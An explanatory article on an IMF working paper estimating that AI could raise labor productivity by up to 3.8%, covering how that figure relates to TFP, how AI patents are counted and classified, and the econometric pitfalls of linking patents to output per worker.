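# The IMF working paper estimating that AI could raise labor productivity by up to 3.8%

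## The IMF estimate and the productivity terms behind it

In September 2026 the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments and monitors the world economy, published a working paper on artificial intelligence (AI) and productivity. Its two main results are that AI could raise aggregate labor productivity (output per unit of labor across a whole economy) by up to 3.8% in the long run, and that AI patent activity raised output per worker by 0.8 to 1.2% between 2000 and 2017.

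If the average worker would otherwise produce $100,000 worth of goods and services a year, a gain of 0.8 to 1.2% would add $800 to $1,200 a year, and a gain of 3.8% would add $3,800. Across a national workforce that is a lot of money, though it would not amount to a new industrial revolution.

The two numbers are not equally reliable. The historical estimate uses past data, with patents as a proxy for AI, and its period ends five years before the release of ChatGPT. The 3.8% figure is a projection, so it needs further assumptions about how AI will spread and what effects it will have once adopted.

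An IMF working paper also carries less authority than an IMF forecast. The Fund's standard notice, included in *The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025), describes working papers as research in progress, which the Fund publishes to invite comment and debate. The views are the authors' own and not necessarily those of the IMF, its board or its management. The series is also large and varied. EconPapers, an online catalog of economics research, lists IMF working papers up to at least number 247 for 2026, on subjects as far apart as Kenyan banks and Brazilian payment systems. The figure of up to 3.8% is therefore an estimate by economists writing in an IMF series, not a forecast by the IMF itself.

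The paper is easy to confuse with two others. *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide* (Imam and Temple, 2026), another IMF working paper from the same month, deals with human capital and how technology reaches poorer countries. *AI and Productivity in Europe* (Misch, Park and colleagues, 2025) simulates the medium-term effect of AI in 31 European countries and estimates a gain of about 1% over five years. The 1% and 3.8% figures measure different things.

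### Labor productivity, TFP and capital deepening

Labor productivity is output divided by labor input, which can be measured in workers or hours. If AI let everyone do the same work in four days instead of five, output per hour would rise by a quarter, but output per worker would not change. Many American productivity statistics are per hour, but the paper's historical result is per worker, so it would not include any benefit that people took as shorter hours.

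Labor productivity can rise through capital deepening, which is an increase in capital per worker, or through growth in total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that the amounts of labor and capital do not explain. If a bakery with four bakers and one oven buys a second oven, the bakers can make more bread because of capital deepening. If the owner instead finds a better order in which to bake the loaves, the same bakers and oven produce more bread, and the gain counts as TFP growth. Economists cannot observe TFP directly, so they calculate its growth by subtracting the contributions of labor and capital growth from output growth.

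AI can raise labor productivity through both TFP and capital. If an insurer's staff use AI to settle more claims with the same computers, its TFP rises. A company that fills a warehouse with AI chips adds to the capital stock, which can raise output per worker even if TFP doesn't change. This makes the current investment boom hard to interpret. In *The World Can't Afford to Get AI Wrong*, IMF managing director Kristalina Georgieva (2026) treats the boom as a boost to demand that lifts growth now, especially in the United States and in the Asian countries that supply the hardware. In her account, the boost to supply, when businesses produce more because they use AI, is mostly still to come. The working paper is about long-run labor productivity, a supply-side effect, so strong GDP growth in a year of heavy data center construction does little to confirm or refute it.

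### Converting one kind of productivity into the other

The two measures are linked by a rule of thumb that comes out of the standard model of economic growth. Write output as

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

where K is capital, L is labor, A is TFP, and α is the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital. Labor's share is the rest, 1 − α. Dividing through by L shows that output per worker depends on TFP and on capital per worker:

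growth in output per worker = growth in TFP + α × growth in capital per worker

Now suppose TFP rises. Each machine earns more than before, so firms invest, and they go on investing until capital has grown in the same proportion as output. At that point capital per worker has risen by the same percentage as output per worker. Put that into the equation, rearrange, and the result is

long-run growth in output per worker = growth in TFP ÷ (1 − α)

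The gain in labor productivity equals the TFP gain divided by labor's share of income. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) starts its model of the US economy from a labor share of 60%. With that share, a 3.8% gain in labor productivity corresponds to a TFP gain of about 2.3%. TFP contributes those 2.3 points directly, and the extra capital contributes 40% of 3.8, or about 1.5 points.

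The OECD working paper *Miracle or Myth?* estimates that AI will add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to TFP growth and 0.4 to 0.9 points to labor productivity growth. The second range is about one and a half times the first, as the rule gives for a labor share of roughly two thirds.

The rule assumes that labor's share of income stays fixed, and AI could break that assumption. A technology that takes over work from people would tend to shift income toward the owners of capital, and Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, model AI this way, as the latest stage of an automation process at least 200 years old. They also point out that capital's share stayed roughly constant through most of the twentieth century while machines took over one task after another, which is the main reason not to worry too much about a shift. In the most extreme scenario of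 Korinek and colleagues, labor's share falls from 60% to 45% by 2030. At 45%, a TFP gain of only 1.7% would be enough to raise labor productivity by 3.8%, although the simple formula is no longer reliable when the share moves that far. A stable share seems a reasonable working assumption for a gain as modest as 3.8%.

The other condition is that firms have had time to build up the extra capital. This takes years, and until then labor productivity rises by less than the full amount. The conversion to a 2.3% TFP gain is therefore right only if the 3.8% already includes the capital that firms add in response. The phrase "long run" suggests that it does. If the 3.8% estimate held capital fixed, it would itself be the TFP gain, and labor productivity would eventually rise by about 6.3%.

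This matters because the best-known forecasts are of TFP. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares two influential papers from 2024, one by Daron Acemoglu and one by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, and both forecast TFP. So do Misch and colleagues, who use Acemoglu's approach. People often drop the label when they repeat a figure. An IMF note for EU finance ministers, *The Impact of AI and Future-Proofing the Economy* (2026), opens by repeating the European result as a cumulative productivity gain of around 1%, where "productivity" means TFP. A minister comparing that 1% with the 3.8% would think one estimate was nearly four times the other. In TFP terms, the figures are 1% and 2.3%, and the 1% covers only five years.

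### Levels, growth rates and years

A gain of 3.8% "in the long run" is a level effect, which means productivity ends up 3.8% higher than it would have been and then grows at its old rate. A growth effect is a lasting rise in the yearly rate itself. At first, the two look the same. If an economy's productivity index starts at 100 and grows 1.5% a year, it reaches 134.7 after 20 years. It would reach 139.8 with either a 3.8% level effect that builds up over those 20 years or a growth effect of 0.19 percentage points a year. After 40 years, the level effect would still leave productivity 3.8% higher, while the growth effect would leave it 7.7% higher, with the lead still growing.

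It isn't yet clear whether AI will raise productivity growth temporarily or for longer. According to Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, some innovations raise productivity growth only while adoption spreads, and the effect fades once the market is saturated. Two kinds of innovation have longer-lasting effects. General-purpose technologies, such as electricity, spread widely, keep improving and lead to further inventions. "Inventions in the method of invention" make research itself more productive. If AI is either of these, a single final figure like 3.8% could leave out much of its eventual effect on productivity.

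A yearly figure, though, is not automatically a growth effect. Georgieva writes that AI could add something like half a percentage point a year to global growth over the next decade. That is a yearly rate with an end date, and after ten years it comes to a level of world output about 5% higher. Her figure is therefore somewhat larger than the working paper's upper limit, not smaller by a factor of seven, as someone comparing 0.5 with 3.8 might suppose. (It also refers to total output and not to output per worker, so the match is loose.)

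Comparing the working paper's results with yearly figures requires spreading them over a number of years. The historical result covers 17 years. The long-run result has no fixed period, because "long run" in growth economics normally means the state an economy reaches once a technology has spread and capital has adjusted to it. The table uses three horizons and converts each figure into TFP with a labor share of 0.6.

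| Total gain in labor productivity | Years | Labor productivity, % a year | TFP equivalent, % a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% (2000–2017, low) | 17 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 1.2% (2000–2017, high) | 17 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| 3.8% | 10 | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| 3.8% | 20 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| 3.8% | 30 | 0.12 | 0.07 |

A 3.8% gain in labor productivity would visibly change a country's growth rate if it came over ten years, but over thirty years it would be hard to distinguish from ordinary noise in the statistics.

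"Up to" ordinarily marks the top of a range, so 3.8% is the most that the estimate allows for, not the most likely outcome. A long-run gain of 1% would be consistent with "up to 3.8%". Each yearly figure for the 3.8% in the table is likewise a maximum for its horizon.

In a paper for the Economic Innovation Group, a US think tank, the economist Chad Syverson puts US labor productivity growth in the 2010s at about 1.5% a year, roughly half the rate of 1995–2004 (EIG 2026). At the 2010s rate, the IMF paper's upper limit of 3.8% equals about two and a half years of normal growth. An economy that gained the full 3.8% would, for example, reach in 2050 the productivity it would otherwise have reached in mid-2052. At the earlier rate, 3.8% equals about fifteen months of growth. Syverson's figures are for US output per hour worked, so the comparison with an aggregate estimate is approximate, but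 a more precise one would give a similar picture.

The historical effect, 0.8 to 1.2%, is even smaller. If productivity grows 1.5% a year, it rises about 29% in 17 years, and the historical effect is only about 3 to 4% of that increase. An effect this small is hard to separate from other changes between 2000 and 2017, including a global financial crisis, so the estimate depends heavily on how well patents measure the spread of AI.

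At the pace of 2000–2017, AI would need between 53 and 80 years to raise labor productivity by 3.8%. Anyone who expects the full gain within two or three decades is assuming that AI will contribute more each year than it did then. That is plausible because AI has become much more capable since 2017, but the historical estimate alone is not enough to establish it.

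## How patents are used to measure AI

Economists can use patents to trace AI back to years like 2005, when little data was collected on how much AI businesses were using. Statistical agencies asked few firms about AI before the late 2010s, and company accounts rarely separate it from other software. A patent gives an inventor the right to stop others from using an invention, usually for up to 20 years, in return for publishing how it works. Each patent carries a date, technical codes, the names and addresses of its inventors and owner, and a written description. Patent offices have kept these records in much the same form for decades, so a researcher can run the same search on patents from 2000 and 2017.

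The IMF working paper's historical result is about AI patent activity, which can be measured in many ways. Researchers have to decide which patents count as AI, match them to countries, industries or occupations, and turn them into a number for each year. The measure depends heavily on these choices. Suppose, for example, that an engineering firm in Munich patents a camera system that hangs over a bottling line and uses software to spot cracked bottles. An American group owns the firm, and its customers are breweries.

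### Which patents count as AI

Neither the US nor the Chinese patent office has an official category for AI, so researchers define their own. *Exploring Artificial Intelligence as a General Purpose Technology with Patent Data* (Hötte, Tarannum and colleagues, 2022) applies four methods of identifying AI patents to US patents granted from 1990 to 2019. One method comes from the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, and another from the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO).

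| Method | What makes a patent AI | Patents found | Would the bottle inspector count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | Its text contains a term from a list, such as "machine learning" or "neural network" | 67,187 | Only if the text uses a listed term |
| Scientific citations | It cites at least one research paper in the field of AI | 178,004 | Only if it cites such a paper |
| WIPO | It has certain technical codes, keywords or a combination of them | 158,652 | Probably, since vision is one of the functions covered |
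| USPTO | A trained classifier labels it AI from its abstract, claims and citations | 595,047 | Probably, since vision is one of the classifier's eight categories |

The largest of the four counts is almost nine times the smallest. Together the methods label 735,565 patents as AI, but all four agree on only 10,859 of them, less than 1.5%. At the end of the 2010s, the last years of the data, growth in AI patents was speeding up according to the keyword and WIPO counts and slowing down according to the other two.

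Small differences in how researchers apply a method also change the number of patents they find. *Quantifying the Benefit of Artificial Intelligence for Scientific Research* (2023) also follows WIPO's approach of combining codes with keywords, but searches for the keywords only in patent titles. It finds about 132,000 US patents from 1976 to 2019. Hötte and colleagues found more over a period 14 years shorter, partly because they also searched abstracts and claims.

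*Owning the Intelligence* (Santarlasci, Rungi and colleagues, 2025) reviews the typical errors of each approach. Technical codes lag behind new technologies. Keywords produce false positives, because the same word can have several meanings and the vocabulary of AI keeps changing. Trained classifiers need many labeled examples, and it is often hard to tell why they labeled a patent as they did. A bottle-inspection machine from 2003 might do everything a modern one does, but a keyword search could miss its patent if the text describes "comparing an image with stored references". The same search could include a patent for an electric toothbrush that mentions machine learning once, as an optional extra.

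A patent classifier's precision is the share of the patents it labels as AI that are AI, and its recall is the share of all AI patents that it finds. In *AI Patents in the United States and China*, Fang, Gu and colleagues (2026) put the USPTO classifier's precision at 40.5% and its recall at 37.5%. At those rates, in a collection with 1,000 AI patents, the classifier would correctly label 375 of them and wrongly label about 550 other patents as AI. Its total of about 925 would be close to the true count, even though most of the patents it labeled were not AI.

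Fang and colleagues trained a newer language model on the USPTO's hand-labeled examples and reached a precision of 97.0% and a recall of 91.3%. Their classifier still labels 876,668 US patents from 1976 to 2023 as AI, about 11% of all those granted. It learned the USPTO's definition of AI, which is broad and includes planning systems and specialized hardware, so poor classification is not the only reason for large counts. High precision and recall show that a classifier applies a definition consistently, but economists still have to decide whether that definition suits their question.

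Classification errors can distort a productivity estimate in either direction. Random errors pull the estimate toward zero, an effect that statisticians call attenuation bias. In a simple regression,

estimated effect = true effect × (real variation in AI ÷ total variation in the measure)

If random errors made up a third of the variation in the measure, a true effect of 1.2% would show up as 0.8%. But the errors are not purely random. Fang and colleagues found that patents that only the USPTO classifier labels as AI have weaker citation links to core AI patents and stronger links to other technologies. If many of those technologies are ordinary software and electronics, an estimate based on these patents could credit AI with gains that came from computers in general. That would be a serious problem for 2000 to 2017, when businesses were also adopting broadband, smartphones and cloud computing.

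### Matching patents to industries, jobs and countries

The easiest way to assign a patent to an industry is to use the industry of its owner. An engineering firm's patent on a bottle inspector would then count toward engineering, although any productivity gain would mostly show up in brewing. This is a common problem with AI patents, because the organizations that invent AI are often not the ones that use it. In the data of Santarlasci and colleagues, AI patenting centers on information technology, manufacturing and education. Education ranks high because universities patent a lot. A measure based on owners would therefore treat education as a leader in AI, even though much of what universities invent is for use elsewhere.

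Some researchers instead try to identify the industry that will use the invention. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of research on AI and employment, describes one project that labeled hundreds of patents by hand, trained an algorithm on them to find other automation patents, and linked the results to industries. Counting patents by the industry expected to use them would put the bottle inspector under brewing. But the link is a prediction, so a patent that could be useful to breweries counts toward brewing even if no brewery ever buys the system.

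The economist Michael Webb developed a way to match patents to jobs through their wording. His method extracts verb-noun pairs from the titles of AI patents, so "Method for detecting defects in bottles" would give "detect, defect". It scores each pair based on how often it appears in AI patents, then looks for the same pairs in O*NET, a US government database that describes the tasks in each occupation. It groups nouns into broader categories before matching, so a patent about bottles can match a task that involves jars. A quality inspector whose tasks include detecting defects would get a high score, while a brewery's sales manager probably would not.

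An occupation's score is a weighted average of its tasks' scores, with more weight on the tasks that matter most to the job. Economists can then calculate a score for an industry or country from the number of people in each occupation. *AI and jobs* describes this kind of matching as more transparent than other text-based methods, because it is easier to see how an occupation got its score. The review also warns that identifying AI patents by keywords alone can miss relevant technologies and include irrelevant ones, and these mistakes carry over into the scores.

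Text overlap is a limited measure even when the list of patents is perfect. A high score means inventors have patented something that resembles part of the job. The score doesn't depend on whether the system is cheap or reliable, or on whether it replaces inspectors or helps them catch more cracks. And if researchers apply the same occupation scores everywhere, a country with many inspectors will appear highly exposed to AI even if its factories have never installed a camera.

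Researchers can also assign a patent to a country in several ways. The patent on the bottle inspector is German by the inventors' addresses and American by the parent company's nationality. It could also be Chinese if the firm files there first and the researcher counts by patent office. Our World in Data's *Artificial intelligence patent applications* (2025) counts by filing office and warns that many patents filed in the United States come from inventors elsewhere. The choice between subsidiary and parent matters because multinationals make up 23% of the firms with AI patents in the data of Santarlasci and colleagues but hold 56% of the patents. None of these methods records where customers use the invention, which matters most for a country's output per worker.

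### Turning patents into a yearly measure

The Munich firm would probably apply for patents on its invention in several countries, such as Germany, the United States and China. Researchers group these applications into a patent family so that they count the invention only once. In *Utility patents granted in artificial intelligence, machine learning, autonomy, and related advances* (2026), the US National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics counts each family once, in the year of its first grant, and assigns it to the places where its inventors live.

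A simple count of patent families gives a breakthrough the same weight as a trivial improvement. One remedy is to give more weight to patents that later patents cite often. This changes which country appears to lead in AI. Santarlasci and colleagues find that China has the most AI patents, while the United States leads in citations. But citations take years to build up. In Hötte and colleagues' data, citations to AI patents from the 1990s came more than 13 years later on average, compared with about four years for patents from the 2010s, mainly because the data end in 2019. Raw citation counts would therefore undervalue the newest patents, so researchers usually compare each patent with others from the same year.

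Stock prices are another way to measure a patent's importance. Fang and colleagues studied how the stock market reacted to patents and found that investors valued AI patents more highly than other patents in both the United States and China. This supports the idea that AI patents describe something commercially valuable. But this method works only for publicly traded companies, and a patent can be valuable to its owner because it keeps competitors out, which does not necessarily make the economy more productive.

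Inventions also stay in use after the year of the patent, so economists often add up past patents into a stock that loses some of its value each year:

stock this year = (1 − δ) × stock last year + new patents this year

Here δ is the depreciation rate, the share of the stock that becomes obsolete each year. Research on innovation often uses 15%. At that rate, a patent from 2000 would have only 6% of its original weight by 2017, so the stock would mostly consist of recent inventions. With no depreciation, the patent would still count in full. It is hard to know which rate fits AI better, because many older techniques are obsolete, but a camera system installed in 2005 may still be in use to inspect bottles.

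Other researchers use the share of patents that involve AI rather than the number of AI patents. *Artificial Intelligence, Domain AI Readiness, and Firm Productivity* (2025) divides how often each technical class appears among AI patents by how often it appears among all patents, then ranks the classes every year. If the class for optical testing scored high, a company working in that field would count as exposed to AI even if it had never patented any AI itself. The paper's main result held without the companies that had applied for AI patents, so the measure seems to capture more than companies' own AI inventions.

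### The growth and geography of AI patenting

*The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) counts 21,806 AI patents published worldwide in 2000 and 101,876 in 2019, a rise of about 8% a year. But AI's share of all patents grew only from around 2% in 2000 to 2.9% in 2020, so most of the increase came from growth in patenting overall. A study would therefore find that AI activity more than quadrupled if it counted AI patents, but rose by less than half if it used their share of all patents.

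The growth was also uneven. In the US data of Hötte and colleagues, all four methods show a slowdown in the early 2000s, when patenting also fell in many other fields, and faster growth after 2010. *The "Gold Rush" in AI and Robotics Patenting Activity* (2026) finds a similar acceleration from the early 2010s in patents for robots with AI functions, which it separates from ordinary robots and from core AI. Much of the AI patenting between 2000 and 2017 therefore took place in the last few years of that period, which left little time for the inventions to affect output per worker before it ended.

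For 2010 to 2023, Santarlasci and colleagues count 220,463 AI patents granted to applicants in China and 80,371 to applicants in the United States. South Korea had 38,054 and Japan 36,436. The European Union had 16,689, and Germany accounted for 42% of those.

Other definitions give very different totals. Fang and colleagues find 651,630 AI patents among those China's patent office granted over the same years, about three times as many as Santarlasci and colleagues attribute to Chinese applicants. Most of the gap probably comes from how the two groups define AI. The Chinese office also grants patents to foreign companies, and Santarlasci and colleagues lack applicant information for about 17% of AI patents, but neither difference seems large enough to explain a threefold gap.

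China's lead is fairly recent. According to Fang and colleagues, the United States was ahead at first, AI patenting in both countries accelerated after the mid-2010s, and China then overtook the United States in patents per year. A study of 2000 to 2017 therefore covers a period when American inventions made up a much larger share of AI patents than they do today.

Patenting has continued to surge since. The law firm Foley & Lardner's *Global AI Patent Surge* (2026) reports over 43,000 Chinese patent families published in 2024 and 2025, more than in the preceding decade. It must use a much narrower category of AI than the other sources, because their Chinese totals for earlier years are far higher. In the same report, Japan rises to third place, ahead of South Korea, largely because of filings by one company, SoftBank, so its rise is not good evidence that AI had spread through Japanese industry.

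### What patents miss

Plenty of AI never appears in a patent. Companies keep some of it secret, researchers publish some of it for anyone to use, and most businesses that use AI buy or download what others have made. Published AI can also be patented. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, in 2017, and Google was granted a US patent on it in 2019. Patents can still be a useful guide if industries with more patented AI also have more unpatented AI. That is plausible for factory equipment, which competitors can often buy and take apart, but less so for finance, where a trading firm can keep its algorithm on its own servers and has good reason not to publish it.

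The law adds to this imbalance. European law excludes computer programs "as such" from patents, and in 2014 the US Supreme Court's decision in *Alice v. CLS Bank* made it harder to patent abstract ideas that run on a computer. A system that inspects a production line with a camera is easier to describe as a technical invention than a program that predicts which borrowers will default. Economists can account for some of these differences by comparing industries within the same country and year, which removes the effect of any rule that applies equally to all of a country's industries. But *Alice* affected some industries much more than others, in the middle of the boom in AI patenting.

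Even within one patent office, whether an application succeeds depends partly on who examines it. *Artificial Intelligence and Skills* (2026) uses differences in how readily Chinese examiners grant patents as a natural experiment. Because the office assigns applications through queues, some firms end up with more AI patents than others mostly by luck, and the paper treats this as random variation in AI capability. This addresses the concern that well-managed firms both patent more and perform better. However, a firm already has the technology when it applies, and a lenient examiner gives it the legal right to exclude competitors. The comparison may therefore measure the value of owning a patent more than the value of using AI.

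The most important problem with using patents to estimate productivity is that they record invention, not adoption. The bottle inspector does not make a brewery more productive until the brewery installs it, which might happen ten years after the patent or never. Researchers can reduce this problem by assigning patents to the industries or jobs that could use them, and they can allow for a delay between patents and output, but neither step measures use directly. If adoption was slow between 2000 and 2017, a small effect on output per worker could mean that AI did little for the businesses that used it, or that it did a lot for very few of them. In the second case, productivity could rise substantially through wider adoption alone.

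Most of the AI patented from 2000 to 2017 differs from the AI that people now use every day. Large language models came later, and in the counts of Fang and colleagues, which run to 2023, the largest categories are planning, vision and hardware. The best argument for using the older patents anyway is that AI may be a general-purpose technology, in which case earlier and later versions could affect the economy in similar ways. Hötte and colleagues found mixed evidence for this. AI patents grew faster than patents in general by all four methods, and the average AI patent drew citations from a wider range of fields than the average patent overall. But citations to AI patents as a group were less evenly spread across fields than citations to patents as a whole. This evidence also concerns how inventions lead to other inventions, and two technologies that are equally general in that sense can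 save very different amounts of labor. A camera that spots cracked bottles takes over one task on a production line, while a language model can write code, draft contracts and answer customers' questions in industries that bought very little AI before 2017.

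## How AI patents were linked to output per worker, 2000–2017

The IMF working paper attributes a gain of 0.8 to 1.2% in output per worker to AI patent activity. This is the difference between what workers produced and what they would have produced with less AI patenting. Economists can't observe the second quantity, so they have to estimate it. The two percentages alone don't show how the paper does this, but most research on patents and productivity uses some form of regression and runs into the same difficulties.

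### What a patent regression compares

A regression estimates how much one thing tends to change when another changes, holding other measured factors constant. For an economist with yearly data on many industries, a standard version would be

ln(y_it) = β × ln(P_i,t−k) + γ × X_it + μ_i + λ_t + ε_it

where ln is the natural logarithm, i is the industry and t is the year. The other symbols mean the following:

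- y is output per worker.
- P is the stock of AI patents relevant to the industry, k years earlier. The delay gives businesses time to adopt the inventions.
- β is the coefficient of interest, the percentage rise in output per worker that goes with a 1% rise in AI patents.
- X stands for control variables, such as workers' education, and γ for their coefficients.
- μ is an industry fixed effect, a constant for each industry that absorbs everything about it that never changes.
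- λ is a year fixed effect, which absorbs anything that hits all industries equally in a given year.
- ε is the error term, which covers everything else.

The same equation works for companies, regions or countries.

Industry fixed effects let the regression compare each industry with its own past. Oil companies produce far more per worker than restaurants, and they did so long before anyone patented AI. Without the fixed effects, the estimated effect of AI could include that gap if oil companies also had more AI patents. Breweries would count as evidence that AI raises output per worker if their output per worker grew faster than other industries' after inventors patented more AI that breweries could use.

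The choice of controls can change the meaning of β, so two economists could get different but valid coefficients from the same data. If X includes capital per worker, the regression holds it constant, so β leaves out capital deepening and is close to an effect on TFP. If X leaves out capital, β also includes the effect of any equipment that firms bought because of AI. Assuming a labor share of 60%, a TFP gain of 0.8 to 1.2% would eventually raise labor productivity by about 1.3 to 2.0%.

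The assumed delay between patenting and output also affects the estimate, because AI patenting accelerated after 2010. A five-year delay links output in 2017 to patents up to 2012, which excludes most of the surge. Counting the whole surge requires assuming no delay, so that inventions raise output in the year they are patented.

A range like 0.8 to 1.2% could express statistical uncertainty or the spread of results from several regressions. Suppose, hypothetically, that one regression gives a gain of 1.0% with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points. The standard error measures how much an estimate would vary by chance, and a 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors each way, so it would run from 0.8 to 1.2%. But economists often report a range because they ran several regressions with different patent measures or controls. If one gave 0.8% and another 1.2%, each with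 a standard error of 0.4 points, the results would be compatible with anything from about zero to 2%. A narrow range across regressions shows that the estimate doesn't depend much on the choice of regression, but not that it is precise.

Standard errors can also be misleadingly small. AI patenting and productivity both change slowly within an industry, so 17 years of data on brewing contain much less information than 17 independent observations. Economists usually account for this by clustering standard errors by industry, which allows an industry's errors to be correlated across years. This normally makes the standard errors larger, and some effects are no longer statistically significant.

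### From a coefficient to the whole economy

To turn β into an economy-wide gain, economists also need to know how much AI activity grew and how large each industry is. Here is an invented example. Output per worker rises by 0.05% for each 1% rise in AI exposure. Exposure rises by 40% in an industry with 30% of the economy's output and by 10% in the rest. The total gain is

0.05 × (0.3 × 40 + 0.7 × 10) = 0.95%

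The first industry becomes 2% more productive and contributes 0.6 percentage points of the total. The rest of the economy becomes only 0.5% more productive but contributes 0.35 points because it is much larger.

For large changes, this multiplication is too rough, and economists use logarithms:

gain = (AI activity at the end ÷ AI activity at the start)^β − 1

The coefficient β that corresponds to a 1% gain in output per worker depends on how AI is measured. It would have to be about 0.006 with the worldwide count of AI patents, which rose almost fivefold from 2000 to 2019, and about 0.027 with AI's share of all patents, which rose by about 45% from 2000 to 2020. Coefficients from different studies are therefore comparable only if the studies measure AI in the same way.

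The result also depends on the scenario that economists compare with actual AI patenting. They could assume that AI patenting stayed at its 2000 level, or that it grew only as fast as other patenting. The second scenario already includes a good deal of growth in AI patenting, so the same β produces a smaller gain.

The right weights for industries depend on how the study measures their output. If it uses value added, which is sales minus the cost of materials and services bought from other firms, an industry's weight is its share of total value added. If it estimates TFP from gross output, which includes those purchases, the weight is the industry's sales divided by GDP, as the economist Charles Hulten proved in 1978. Suppose glassmakers account for 1% of GDP by value added but have sales worth 2% of GDP. A 10% rise in their gross-output TFP adds about 0.2% to the economy, because buyers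 such as breweries get more out of the same resources. Weighting by value added would give only about 0.1%.

Fixed weights also don't account for workers moving between industries. Suppose 30 of an economy's 100 workers make software, producing $150,000 each, and 70 provide care, producing $50,000 each. AI then makes the software workers 10% more productive. If everyone stays in the same job, output per worker across the economy rises by 5.6%. But if customers want no more software than before, the industry needs fewer than 28 workers, and the rest move into care. Output per worker across the economy then rises by only 1.7%, measured at the original prices.

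Economists call this drag a Baumol effect, after William Baumol, who studied why slow-growing services take up more of the economy over time. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues point out in *Should AI stay or should AI go?* that high-productivity, knowledge-intensive services are generally the most exposed to AI, so the effect could matter here. Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026), in *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, allow for it by projecting AI's effect on 65 US industries separately and combining the results in a model of the whole economy. A historical study that multiplies a coefficient by fixed industry weights leaves it out. The error is probably small for a total gain of around 1% over 17 years, unless nearly all of the gain came from a few industries.

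### Other explanations for the link

Even a precise β may not measure the effect of AI, because higher productivity can also lead to more patents. If breweries have an excellent decade, they can afford new equipment, and inventors have more reason to design AI bottle inspectors for them. Output per worker and AI patents would then rise together even if the inspectors were useless. Comparing output with patents from earlier years helps, but inventors may patent in fields that they expect to do well. Adding future patents to the regression can help detect this problem. If patents from 2012 appear to raise productivity in 2008, something other than adoption is driving the result.

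A stronger remedy is to use an instrument, a variable that changes AI patenting but affects productivity in no other way. For German breweries, an economist might use AI patents for brewing in other countries, since a good year for German breweries has little influence on inventors in Japan. The instrument fails if something affects brewing worldwide, such as a fall in the price of barley.

To study regions, economists often use a shift-share instrument, which combines each region's mix of industries in an early year with the national growth of AI in each industry. A region with many software jobs in 2000 gets a high score, whatever its own companies did later. The method works only if output per worker would otherwise have grown similarly in regions with many software jobs and regions with few. That is hard to believe for 2000 to 2017, when the internet transformed the software industry.

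*AI Innovation and Firm Performance in the Medical Device Industry* (2026) uses several stages of estimation and instruments, which don't guarantee a believable answer. It predicts how likely each firm is to introduce an AI device, then relates that probability to value added per employee. A 1% increase in the probability goes with a rise in labor productivity of 0.85 to 0.98% among small firms and 1.62 to 1.87% among all firms.

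If the probability runs from 0 to 1, as it normally does in such models, the coefficients for all firms imply that a firm certain to introduce an AI device is 5 to 6.5 times as productive as one with no chance of doing so. For small firms, the ratio is 2.3 to 2.7. A new device, such as a scanner, seems unlikely to cause differences this large. The regressions include country and industry fixed effects, but these do not remove differences between firms in the same industry, so much of the apparent effect probably comes from the kind of firm that can develop AI. The paper's term "productivity premium" therefore describes the result better than "causal effect" would.

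Even correctly classified AI patents may stand in for computers in general, because industries with a lot of patented AI also tended to buy more software, faster networks and better databases. If the regression leaves these out, then

estimated β = true β + (effect of computing × rise in computing that goes with a 1% rise in AI patents)

Suppose the true β is 0.01, output per worker rises by 0.05% for each 1% rise in computing, and computing rises by 0.4% for each 1% rise in AI patents. The regression would then give 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.03, three times the true effect. These numbers are invented, but an error of that size would turn a gain of 0.3% into one of 0.9%.

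Controlling for other patents is a partial solution. *The impact of artificial intelligence on labour productivity* covers 5,257 companies worldwide that each applied for at least one AI patent between 2000 and 2016. AI patents were associated with an additional gain in labor productivity even after controlling for the companies' other patents. This makes it less likely that AI patents are only a sign of an inventive company. Computing could still have influenced the result, because a company can buy a lot of software without patenting anything.

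The year fixed effects control for recessions, but they also remove any benefit of AI that reaches every industry equally. If AI raised output per worker by 2% in factories and by 1% everywhere else, the regression would capture only the one-percentage-point difference. Economists call the lost part the missing intercept. Better web search and spam filtering, for example, helped offices in almost every industry, so a comparison of industries could miss most of their effect.

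Bias can also make the estimated effect too large. If companies with AI take customers from companies without it, output per worker rises in the first group and falls in the second. A regression measures the gap between them, which is larger than the gain to the economy. If AI only moved sales from one company to another, the regression would still show a sizable effect, although total output hadn't changed. This risk is greater when comparing companies than industries, since most competitors belong to the same industry.

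### Evidence from a whole economy over time

An economist can avoid the missing intercept by following a whole economy through time, as *AI news shocks and the macroeconomy* (2025) does for the United Kingdom. Its "news shocks" are unexpected signs that technology will improve, derived from AI patents with the help of an instrument. To trace what happens to the economy after a shock, the paper uses a vector autoregression, a set of equations that predicts several economic series from their own and each other's past values.

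Output, investment, wages and hours worked all rose persistently, and unemployment fell. Total factor productivity rose immediately and stayed higher. With older technologies, it typically follows an S-shaped path, rising slowly at first and then faster as adoption spreads. The paper attributes the immediate rise to how quickly software and data-driven AI can spread.

That explanation is possible but fits poorly with how few businesses used AI in this period. Measured TFP also rises when firms work their existing staff and machines harder, as they do in a boom, unless the data are adjusted for this. If good news about AI encourages companies to invest and hire, output can rise well before AI makes anyone more productive. The British results are therefore better evidence that news about AI affects the economy than that AI quickly raised efficiency.

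Comparing many industries provides more cases to study than one country's history, but it misses any effects of AI that all the industries share. A national time series includes those effects, though it is hard to separate them from everything else that happened in the same months. The evidence would be strongest if both methods gave similar answers. The British study points in the same direction as the IMF estimate, but it measures responses to shocks rather than AI's total contribution over 17 years, so it can't confirm the range of 0.8 to 1.2%.

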